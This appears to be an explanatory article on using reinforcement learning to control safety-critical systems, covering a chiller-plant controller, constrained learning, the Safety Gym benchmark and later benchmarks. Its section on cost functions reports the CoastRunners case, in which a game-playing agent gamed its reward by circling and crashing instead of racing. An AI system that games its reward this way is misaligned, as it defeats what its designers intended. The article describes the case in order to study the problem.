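# Deploying reinforcement learning in safety-critical settings: from benchmark results to large-scale use

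## Reinforcement learning, safety-critical systems and the judgement that it is not ready

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the system receives a numerical score, called the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The method suits problems where people can judge a result more easily than they can work out how to produce it. Its best-known successes are in games such as Go.

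Engineers would also like to use reinforcement learning to run physical equipment such as robots, vehicles, power grids and the machinery of large buildings. An error there can injure someone or disable essential infrastructure, and researchers have long held that the method is not ready for wide use in such settings.

### A controller for a building's cooling

A chiller plant makes the cold water that cools a large building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how engineers from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane used reinforcement learning to run two such plants. One served a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

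Every five minutes the controller reads 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flow rates and whether each machine is on. These measurements make up the *state*. The controller then picks an *action*, a set of twelve numbers that set targets, such as the temperature of the chilled water, and switch equipment on or off. The *reward* is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes, so using 40 kilowatt-hours gives a reward of −40. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is 288 rewards if the episode lasts a day. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps each state to an action.

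Reinforcement learning is designed to maximize the return because actions have delayed effects. A setting that saves power now may leave the water too warm and require more power an hour later.

Researchers write a problem of this kind as a Markov decision process, ⟨S, A, P, r, γ⟩. Here S is the set of states and A the set of actions, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, r(s, a) is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. The task is to find the policy π with the highest expected return:

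E_π [ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], summed over the time steps t = 0 to T.

With γ set to 1, this is the plain sum. Luo and colleagues used a plain sum over a fixed look-ahead period, partly because facility managers find it easier to understand than discounting. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real plants seldom meet this condition, because 50 sensors cannot capture everything that matters, and Luo and colleagues admit that this is true of their own.

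Their controller uses several neural networks, retrained every day on all the data so far, to predict how a candidate action would affect energy use and 24 other quantities that have to stay within limits. At each step the program samples 100,000 permissible actions, discards those it predicts will break a limit, and usually takes the one with the best predicted energy use. Occasionally it favours an action on which the networks disagree, because trying that action yields new information. This is called *exploration*. A learning system needs some exploration, but it creates a safety problem because some of the actions it tries will turn out badly.

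### What makes a system safety-critical

In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), the computer scientist John Knight gave the customary definition of a safety-critical system as one whose failure might endanger human life, cause substantial economic loss or do extensive environmental damage. The traditional cases are aircraft controls, medical devices, weapons and nuclear plants. Knight added the less obvious cases of electricity, water, transport and telecommunications, arguing that a long loss of the emergency telephone service will certainly injure or kill people.

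Whether a system is safety-critical depends on the consequences of its failure, not on the kind of machine it is. A cooling controller that lets an office get stuffy is only a nuisance, but the same controller belongs in Knight's category if it keeps the computers of an ambulance dispatch centre from overheating. According to *Safety Critical*, an online reference entry from the engineers' association IEEE, such systems have special requirements for development, verification and the evidence of reliability that engineers must produce before deployment.

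A high average return does not provide that kind of evidence. Suppose one policy scores 99 in every episode. Another scores 101 in 9,999 episodes out of 10,000, but wrecks the plant in the remaining one and scores −1,000. The second policy has the better average, about 100.9, and would rank higher on a benchmark. But Knight reports that the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B reactor was required to fail no more than once per 10,000 demands, a limit the second policy would only just meet.

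A designer can enlarge the penalty for wrecking the plant, but someone then has to choose its size. Luo and colleagues found such figures very hard to elicit, even for a cooling plant, where the stakes are modest, so they set limits instead. Limits on actions are easy to guarantee, since the program never proposes a setting outside the permitted range. But limits on later sensor readings depend on a forecast, and Luo and colleagues could guarantee compliance only if the forecast was right. The building's ordinary management system still checked each action from the learned policy and could change it before it reached the equipment.

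### Three ways to put a learned policy into service

Engineers can train a policy in a simulator, stop the learning, and install the result as a fixed rule, called a *frozen policy*. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, cite a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. Its makers trained it entirely in simulation, where crashes did no harm, and then let it race without further updates. Gazi and colleagues attribute its success to a simulator very close to the target and a target that hardly changes from one race to the next. A chiller plant meets neither condition very well, because a physical model of a large building takes a great deal of work to build, and equipment, weather and occupancy all shift.

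A policy can learn from past records when no good simulator exists. Most plants already have a controller, and its logs show which actions it took and what followed. Nobody has to experiment on the equipment, at least until the new policy takes over. But a cautious controller visits few states and almost never breaks a safety limit, so its logs contain very little about the situations that a new policy most needs to avoid. Engineers also have to estimate how the new policy would perform before running it. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, and it gets harder the more the new policy differs from the old one.

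The remaining option is to keep learning on the real system. The cooling controller started from past records, and each day's operation then supplied data for the next day's policy. Such a system can adapt as a plant ages, but it also explores on equipment that people depend on, and the policy an engineer examined last month is no longer the one running. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its roadmap for AI safety assurance, calls for separate methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. According to the roadmap, as quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile".

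Published results are a poor guide to learning on a real system, because most come from simulators and many exploit what only a simulator allows. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two purposes that papers tend to conflate. A researcher who wants the best policy for a given simulator may run many copies at once, rewind to any state, and keep the best policy found during training. A researcher who uses the simulator as a stand-in for learning on a real system should allow one copy and no rewinding, and should count all the reward earned during learning. PQN, a well-regarded algorithm, uses up to 1,024 parallel copies of its environment, whereas the owner of a building has only one building to learn on. Vandergrift and colleagues also show a learning curve that climbs and then decays, which is a good result for the first purpose, because the researcher can save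 the policy from the peak, but a failure for the second.

The harm a bad policy can do also depends on where engineers attach it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four positions in a building's heating and cooling system. A learned policy can tune an existing feedback controller, replace that controller, work with a planner that uses a model of the building, or set the targets that ordinary controllers then track. The chiller policy set targets, so the conventional controllers stayed in place beneath it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues criticise the literature for habitually presenting reinforcement learning as the successor to older control, when a designer has to justify its place in the system.

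### The judgement of 2019

Two papers from 2019 argued that reinforcement learning was not ready, and both were by people who wanted it to succeed. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of the AI company OpenAI wrote that it was "not yet fully mature or ready to serve as an 'off-the-shelf' solution". ("Deep" means that neural networks do the learning.) This statement, from the paper's introduction, is an informed opinion rather than a measurement. The same sentence recommends reinforcement learning for hard problems that nothing else could yet solve.

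Most successes so far had come from simulators, where mistakes have no consequences. They expected training to move into the real world because good simulators would be lacking for very complex systems and for systems that deal with people. A power-grid controller that tries something harmful in order to learn would then damage a real grid. They released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that score unsafe behaviour separately from success, to measure progress on this problem. Language models trained partly by reinforcement learning have since come into mass use, so the judgement that reinforcement learning is not ready applies here to control, where an error does physical harm or damages critical infrastructure.

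Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, were more specific. Writing from Google and DeepMind, they named nine obstacles between research results and working products:

1. Learning from fixed logs: the policy has to start from records that another controller produced.
2. Few samples from the real system: each trial takes real time and money, and the policy must behave acceptably while it learns.
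3. Large, continuous state and action spaces: there are many sensors and many adjustable settings, with far too many combinations to try.
4. Safety constraints: the system should never, or only rarely, cross certain limits, during learning as well as afterwards.
5. Partial observability and change: sensors miss things such as wear in a motor or build-up in a pipe, and the system's behaviour drifts or varies.
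6. Unclear or conflicting rewards: owners often cannot say exactly what they want, their goals compete, and a factory needs a policy that works on every robot and not just on average.
7. Explainability: operators want to understand what a policy is doing, above all after a failure.
8. Real-time operation: the policy must produce each action at the speed of the system, which may mean milliseconds for a robot and minutes for a building.
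9. Delays: sensors report late, equipment responds late, or the reward arrives long after the action that earned it.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues thought that many systems present all nine obstacles to some degree, though not every system does. Researchers had worked on each obstacle separately, but very little work dealt with all of them together, which a product would need.

The cooling project, whose paper Mankowitz later co-wrote, ran into obstacles on the list. A month of operation gave only about 10,000 training examples. Energy use and the constrained sensor readings responded to actions on different time scales, so the engineers had to use separate look-ahead periods. They still got a working system by adding much hand-built knowledge about chillers, and it used roughly 9 and 13 per cent less energy at the two sites than Trane's own controller. The obstacles are better seen as engineering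 work to be done than as proof that reinforcement learning cannot be deployed.

More recent authors repeat parts of the list. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi and colleagues still find a "substantial gap" between research and deployment, although they focus mainly on systems that interact with people, such as health apps. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) again lists sample inefficiency and safety among the main barriers for robots, because most algorithms need millions of interactions, which wear out hardware and can be dangerous. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues tested the method in a house. They estimate that in another house it would take about a third less engineering effort than model predictive control,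 an established technique that plans ahead with a model of the building. But they had trouble starting the learned controller safely, and they call its practical use in home heating and cooling "largely undemonstrated".

Reviewers may keep listing a problem because it is unsolved, or only because listing it is customary. The two papers from 2019 are now old, and the following sections examine how much of their judgement still holds.

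### From simulator result to fielded system

Readiness is also a matter of degree. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) proposes six maturity levels for deep reinforcement learning systems, loosely modelled on the readiness scales that engineers use for other technology.

| Level | Name | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Toy demo | One environment, one random seed, a reward curve |
| 1 | Research prototype | Several seeds, well-tuned rival methods, tests of each component, task measures |
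| 2 | Robust simulator result | Trials under stress and in unfamiliar scenarios, a simulator checked against real data, a study of the failures |
| 3 | Shadow-ready system | Logs from shadow mode, a policy card, monitoring during operation, a safety filter that replaces harmful actions |
| 4 | Limited deployment | People overseeing a policy with restricted powers, canary tests, a way to return to the old controller |
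| 5 | Auditable adaptive system | Constant monitoring, updates made safely, the means to replay incidents, a process for governance |

A random seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, and results can differ a lot from one seed to another. A policy card is a document that records what a policy learned from, where it is valid and where it should not be trusted. In shadow mode, the policy receives live data and proposes actions, which are logged but not executed, while the existing controller stays in charge. In a canary test, the policy executes a limited set of actions, with a way to return to the old controller if something goes wrong.

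Bista places many papers in the field at level 1 but gives no count. Under this scheme, industrial systems should aim for level 3 before anyone claims they are relevant to deployment, and safety-critical systems should not go beyond level 4 without rigorous review by domain specialists.

The scheme is one author's proposal, and the table lists kinds of evidence but not amounts, such as how many weeks of shadow running are enough or how rare failures must be. Some systems also fit the levels poorly. The chiller policy alternated days with the old policy and ran under the building's own safety checks, which suggests level 4, but it retrained daily, which belongs to level 5. A frozen policy in wide, routine use has no obvious level, because the only level above limited deployment is for systems that adapt.

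## Safety Gym: how the benchmark works and what it found

Before 2019, researchers had no common test for safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm along the way. Each group used its own simulated tasks and scoring, so their methods were hard to compare. Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym as a common benchmark and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements.

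### A limit on cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, each action brings a *cost* as well as a reward. The reward measures progress on the task, and the cost counts unsafe events. If J_r(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost per episode, the problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the *cost limit*, a number that the designer chooses.

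Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers and incurs a cost of 1 for each second it spends in an aisle where people walk. The designer sets the cost limit, d, at 25 per shift. One policy delivers 40 parcels per shift at an average cost of 60, and another delivers 30 at an average cost of 20. The second policy is the right answer because the first exceeds the limit, and this would be true even if the first delivered 400 parcels.

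Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes is the usual reference for the mathematics. These processes add costs and limits to the Markov decision process described earlier. A designer can use several costs, each with its own limit. An average may hide a few very bad episodes, so the limit can also take a stricter form. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of a high-cost episode, on the average cost of the worst episodes, and on the expected cost in every state. Their experiments used one cost and a limit on its average.

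### Why not subtract a penalty?

The simpler approach is to include safety in the reward by picking a weight w and training the system to maximise reward minus w times cost. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can tell before training which weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing useful.

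*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how narrow the usable range of penalty weights can be. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalized for leaving a safe zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran well but spent far too much time outside the safe zone. With a weight of 5, it mostly stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward. An engineer could look for a better weight between 1 and 5, but would have to train the robot again for each value, and on real equipment each training run could do damage.

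A fixed weight also gives the designer no control over what happens during training. Even a weight that eventually produces a safe policy may allow a great deal of harm before then.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, illustrates the difference between penalties and limits with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the fares are high enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Luo and colleagues chose limits over penalties for their cooling plants for much the same reason.

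Ray and colleagues also appeal to standard safety engineering, in which engineers identify a system's hazards and keep the system away from them. They argue that a safety requirement usually has a level at which it is met, and that reducing the measured cost below that level brings no useful gain. A cost limit expresses this directly. The argument works well for a speed limit or a maximum temperature, but less well for collisions with people, because fewer is always better and setting the limit d above zero means accepting some.

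The Safety Gym paper rejects two other definitions of safety. Some researchers call a system safe if its return never falls too low or varies too much, but this confuses doing the task badly with doing harm. Others call a system safe if it can undo everything it does. This rule is sensible for some robots, but it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

### Lagrangian methods: a penalty that adjusts itself

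The most common way to solve the constrained problem keeps the penalty but lets the training program set its weight. The program works with the expression

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is a penalty weight that may not fall below zero. The program alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, and then it changes λ according to how the measured cost compares with the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the second step as

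λ_new = max(0, λ + K (J_c − d)),

where K sets how fast the weight moves.

Suppose λ is 0.5, K is 0.01 and d is 25, and the latest batch of episodes had an average cost of 60. The cost is 35 over the limit, so the new weight is 0.5 + 0.01 × 35 = 0.85. Suppose also that a shortcut through a dangerous area gains 3 points of reward and adds 5 points of cost. The shortcut was worth 3 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 under the old weight, so training encouraged it, but it is worth 3 − 0.85 × 5 = −1.25 under the new weight, so training now discourages it. If the average cost later drops to 15, the weight falls by 0.1 and training penalizes cost slightly less relative to reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

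The method's weakness is that the multiplier, the weight on the safety penalty, reacts late. It adds up past violations, so it reaches the right level only after the policy has been over the limit for some time. It then stays high after violations have fallen, which makes the policy overcautious until the multiplier drops and the cycle starts again. Achiam and colleagues saw a sudden version of this with their four-legged robot. The robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates into training. Violations then rose sharply because the multiplier had settled at a level that suited a robot that could barely move.

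Starting with a very high multiplier does not solve the problem. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simpler robot with a starting multiplier of 1,000 instead of 0, the robot stayed within its limit but could earn much less reward. The mathematical guarantees for Lagrangian methods, where they hold, apply to the final policy, not to the policies during training.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

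Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit throughout training. It works out a new penalty weight at each update instead of adjusting the old one, so there is no lag. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its return and cost.
2. Use those records to predict the return and cost of slightly different policies.
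3. Among the policies whose predicted cost is within the limit, and which stay close to the current policy, move to the one with the best predicted return. If none qualifies, ignore the reward and move in the direction that cuts cost fastest.
4. Check the proposed policy against the estimates from the batch, and shorten the step until it passes.

The prediction in step 2 relies on a quantity called the *cost advantage*, A_c(s, a). This is the extra future cost the system can expect if it takes action a in state s instead of following its current policy. The predicted cost of a new policy π′ is

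J_c(π) + (1 / (1 − γ)) × E[A_c(s, a)],

where the average runs over states that the *old* policy π visited and actions that the new policy π′ would choose there. The factor γ is the discount that shrinks later costs.

A new policy will visit states that the records don't cover, and the prediction doesn't account for them. Step 3 therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one. CPO measures the distance between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and requires its average to stay below a small number δ. The set of policies within this limit is called the *trust region*.

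Achiam and colleagues proved that if an update solves this problem exactly, the cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, that comes from letting the new policy choose the next action. The proof covers the worst case, and the worst case can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 140. Yet a policy that did something unsafe at every step for ever would have a discounted cost of only 100, so with these values the bound rules nothing out. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that guarantees the limit itself, but it takes steps too small to be practical.

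CPO still did well in its developers' own tests. They trained simulated robots to run in circles without leaving a safe zone and to collect apples while avoiding bombs. In the simplest tasks, CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit, while the Lagrangian method often exceeded it or stayed well below it. In most of these tests, CPO also had a safety margin. A learned model predicted how likely the robot was to enter an unsafe state soon, and the program added that probability to the cost.

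### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym was meant to be harder than earlier benchmarks. It runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each environment, a robot must complete a task in an arena that contains things it should avoid.

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on a plane, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it must coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

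The robots have three tasks. In Goal, the robot drives or walks to a marked spot, and a new spot appears when it arrives. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it moves a box onto a marked spot. The robot earns a large reward for completing a task and small rewards for getting closer, which make learning easier.

Ray and colleagues provide five kinds of hazard:

| Hazard | What it is | What counts as unsafe |
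|---|---|---|
| Hazard area | A circle on the ground that does not block movement | Entering it |
| Vase | A small, fragile block | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A fixed, rigid obstacle | Touching it |
| Wrong button | A button that is not lit | Pressing it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves around the arena | Touching it |

Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no hazards and tests whether a robot can learn the task. Level 1 has some hazards and level 2 has many more. This makes 27 environments, 18 of which have a cost.

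The simulator draws a new layout at the start of each episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route and has to learn to avoid hazards wherever they are. But Ray and colleagues did not set aside separate layouts for testing, and every layout in an environment comes from the same random process. The scores therefore measure how well a policy performs on new layouts from that process, not how well it performs under *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use.

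The robots also have an easier time perceiving their surroundings than real ones do. Their main sensor imitates lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But the simulator computes the readings from the objects' known positions and reports each kind of object separately, so a robot never has to tell a vase from the box it should push.

The cost is 1 for any time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Pressing the wrong button for one step counts as much as hitting a gremlin, and two unsafe interactions in the same step count once. An unsafe interaction doesn't break anything or end the episode, so a robot can drive through a hazard area and keep collecting reward on the other side. A policy that ignores the cost will often do this, which creates a trade-off between high reward and low cost.

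### Three measures

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting three numbers for each training run:

- the average return of the final policy
- the average cost per episode of the final policy
- the *cost rate*, which is all the cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps

Safety Gym includes the cost rate to measure harm done during training, which cannot be judged from the final policy. That harm would matter greatly if training moved from simulators to real machines, as Ray and colleagues expected. Some earlier papers compared cost curves by eye, while others counted every unsafe state that a system entered during training. Ray and colleagues favour counting, and they include all the cost rather than only the part above the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk. They prefer a rate to a total because it allows a rough comparison of runs of different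 lengths.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that the cost rate has flaws. A training run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same rate as a steady run, even though the steady run is preferable. Because the rate is averaged over all of training, a very long run can also have a low rate despite a dangerous start.

Safety Gym ranks any policy that exceeds the cost limit below any policy that stays within it. If two policies both stay within the limit, one ranks above the other only if it has a higher return without a higher cost rate, or a lower cost rate without a lower return. This ordering reflects the constrained problem, in which a higher return cannot make up for exceeding the limit.

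### What the experiment found

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms. Two were standard methods that ignored cost, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization). Two more, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, added the self-adjusting penalty to these. The fifth was CPO.

Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 25. A policy could therefore spend 2.5 per cent of its time doing something unsafe and still pass. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Ray and colleagues repeated every run with three random seeds.

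A run that averaged a cost of 25 per episode throughout would have a cost rate of 0.025, which means 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps and 2.5 million over 100 million. In an online discussion of safe exploration, Aray, a commenter who had worked on Safety Gym, repeated a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms of the kind they tested discard their experience after each update, so they have to keep encountering unsafe events to keep learning about them.

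Because the tasks differ in difficulty, Ray and colleagues divided each score by the score of ordinary PPO in the same environment and then averaged. PPO therefore scores 1 on everything. These are the averages over all 18 environments:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
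| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

"Violation" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, divided by how far PPO's does. If PPO has an average cost of 125 in some environment, 100 over the limit of 25, then a violation of 0.026 means a cost of about 27.6. A violation of 0.593 means a cost of about 84, more than three times the limit.

PPO-Lagrangian thus came close to obeying the limit, but it kept only about a quarter of the return that PPO earned by ignoring safety. Its cost rate of 0.245 means it also did about a quarter as many unsafe things per training step as PPO. CPO kept 78 per cent of the return and would look better on return alone, but it removed only about two fifths of the excess cost, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods under Ray and colleagues' rule. The rule ranks neither Lagrangian method above the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher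 return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

Some loss of return is unavoidable, because a safe robot has to go around any hazard area on the shortest path to the goal. A safe policy should therefore not be expected to match PPO's score. Nobody knows the best return a safe policy could earn in these environments, so readers cannot tell from the 0.24 figure how much of the loss came from the limit itself and how much from poor learning.

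The results for the separate robots help to answer that. Each cell gives the return followed by the violation:

| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.0 / 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.054 / 0.019 |
| CPO | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

PPO-Lagrangian roughly met the limit on Doggo, but its return was 0.0, about what a robot that stood still would have scored. Ordinary PPO taught Doggo to walk and complete its tasks, and the Lagrangian methods found safe and useful policies in several of the Point environments. The algorithms could learn to walk or to avoid hazards, but they failed when they had to do both. One plausible explanation is that the robot stumbles into many things early in training, which drives up the penalty before it can walk well enough to earn much reward.

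CPO failed on Doggo in the opposite way. Its violation of 1.065 means it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did, while earning about half of PPO's return. Doggo also accounts for much of CPO's poor average. On Point and Car alone, CPO's return was about 0.9 and its violation about 0.36, so it still went well over the limit.

The Lagrangian methods earned lower returns at level 2, which has more hazards than level 1. PPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.354 to 0.126 and TRPO-Lagrangian's from 0.509 to 0.153, while both methods stayed close to the limit.

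### How far to trust the comparison

The result for CPO contradicted the 2017 tests, and Achiam was an author of both papers. OpenAI's announcement called the Lagrangian methods "surprisingly better than CPO". Ray and colleagues think that the approximations in CPO's predictions failed because the new environments were harder. This is consistent with the method, since its guarantee depends on solving each update exactly. But their 2019 version of CPO also left out the learned safety margin that Achiam and colleagues had used in most of their 2017 tests. The margin had made a visible difference in those tests, although CPO had nearly met its limits without it.

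Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand, and they warn that none of the scores shows the best an algorithm can do. They also used only three seeds. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark that keeps the limit of 25, used ten seeds and found that estimates became steadily more certain up to about five. Small differences in the tables, such as 0.018 against 0.026, therefore mean little. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is much too wide to dismiss on these grounds, and another benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), reports the same pattern. Lagrangian methods did best on safety, while methods in the CPO family kept a high return but were less safe, above all with complicated robots.

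Achiam, who introduced CPO, wrote in the doctoral thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that Safety Gym had served to "find the limits of CPO" and had prompted a change of direction. The new direction was to repair the Lagrangian method. Stooke and colleagues noticed that the method's update rule is what control engineers call an *integral* controller, which responds to accumulated error. These controllers tend to overshoot and oscillate, so engineers usually add a *proportional* term, which responds to the present error, and a *derivative* term, which responds to how fast the error is growing. Stooke and colleagues added both terms to the multiplier.

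In the earlier example, the multiplier rose by 0.35 when the cost was 35 over the limit. A proportional term with a strength of 0.02 would immediately add another 0.7, and would remove it as soon as the cost came back to the limit. The derivative term raises the penalty when the cost is climbing quickly, even before the cost reaches the limit.

The change damped the swings in cost and gave better combinations of return and safety than the original Safety Gym results, including on Doggo. But these results do not directly overturn the score of 0.0, because Stooke and colleagues used looser limits for Doggo, 50 in one Goal environment and between 50 and 200 in a Button environment. A limit of 200 allows a fifth of all steps to be unsafe. Their policies also had a form of memory, unlike those of Ray and colleagues.

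Researchers are still working on the same fault. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the three-term controller with one that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reports tests only in simulation and leaves real robots to future work. Newer methods also build on CPO, including *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Lagrange multiplier remains the most widely used approach, but the usual single multiplier cannot enforce a separate limit in every state. Safety Gym's tasks are also still in use. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) rebuilt some of them to run many copies at once on graphics processors.

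### Who writes the cost function?

All these methods assume that the cost function is correct. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that writing a correct one is the hard part. People have trouble writing a reward that captures what they want, and there is no obvious reason they would do better with a cost. On this view, adding a separate cost only moves the problem from the reward to the cost.

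The standard example of a faulty reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with racing well. Instead, the system steered the boat in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

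DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward *shaping*, which means giving extra rewards along the way to make learning easier. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the extra rewards cancel out over any closed loop. If the boat had gained points for moving forward along the course and lost them for moving back, driving in a circle would have earned it nothing.

A cost limit would have helped only partly. If the researchers had counted collisions and fires as costs, the boat would have had to circle more carefully, but it could still have circled forever without finishing the race. The researchers would also have needed to think of collisions and fires beforehand. Safety Gym has a small omission of this kind. Its level 1 Goal environments contain one vase that the cost function ignores, so a robot can knock it over in every episode and still record zero cost.

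Ray and colleagues answer the objection by saying that constraints can be combined with other remedies. Researchers had already developed ways to learn a reward from human data, for example by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer, and the same techniques could be used to learn a cost. They conjecture that learning the reward and the cost separately would be easier, for two reasons. First, dividing instructions into things to do and things not to do narrows what the learning program has to search. Second, prohibitions carry over between jobs better than goals do. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both.

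They offer these points as conjectures, and their experiments do not test them, because every cost in Safety Gym is written by hand and correct by definition. OpenAI's article on the boat race gives a reason to doubt the claim about transfer. It describes a hypothetical system that learns from many racing games in which driving off the road brings only a small penalty. Such a system might wrongly treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes are much higher. A learned prohibition could fail in the same way. For example, a cost for touching people might be wrong for a robot moved from a warehouse to a hospital, where some touching is part of the job.

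Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose post began the discussion that Aray joined, regarded constraints as part of the objective, "only specified slightly differently". This fairly describes what the designer has to write. Once a Lagrangian method has settled on a multiplier, the policy maximises reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, just as it would with a penalty chosen in advance, and both methods ignore any event missing from the cost function. The practical advantage of a constraint is that the designer sets a limit people can discuss and check, which they can't do with a penalty weight of 3. An engineer can discuss with an operator or a regulator whether one collision in 10,000 trips is acceptable, and then count collisions to see whether a policy meets that limit.

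## Later safe-learning benchmarks and what their scores leave out

Safety Gym's successors offer more kinds of robot, more algorithms and much faster simulators. Most still score a policy by its average cost per episode, often against the same limit of 25.

### safe-control-gym, Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD

The Safety Gym experiments compared learning algorithms only with one another, although control engineers have long had other ways to keep a machine within limits. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) ran learned and conventional controllers on the same tasks in *safe-control-gym*. The tasks use simple systems, either a cart that balances a pole or a small drone that moves in one or two dimensions. A designer can set limits that apply at every time step and give the controller the system's equations of motion. The simulator can also add sensor noise, push the drone as wind would, or change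 the weight of a part.

One of the conventional controllers used model predictive control and corrected its model as data came in. Yuan and colleagues started it with a model whose physical parameters were 150 per cent too high. Before it had learned anything, it performed as well as two standard reinforcement learning algorithms did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated practice. It reached its best performance with at most a tenth of their data. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to the head start from having a reasonable model, even an inaccurate one.

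safe-control-gym can also test a policy under conditions it did not meet in training. One policy, trained against an adversary that interfered with its actions, coped well with random noise in those actions but less well with a pole of a different length. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that such options may make the suite more suitable than Safety Gym for research on moving policies from simulators to real robots. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis, uses it to measure robustness and transfer as well as obedience to limits. But all the systems are simulated, and they are far simpler than most machines that need a learned controller.

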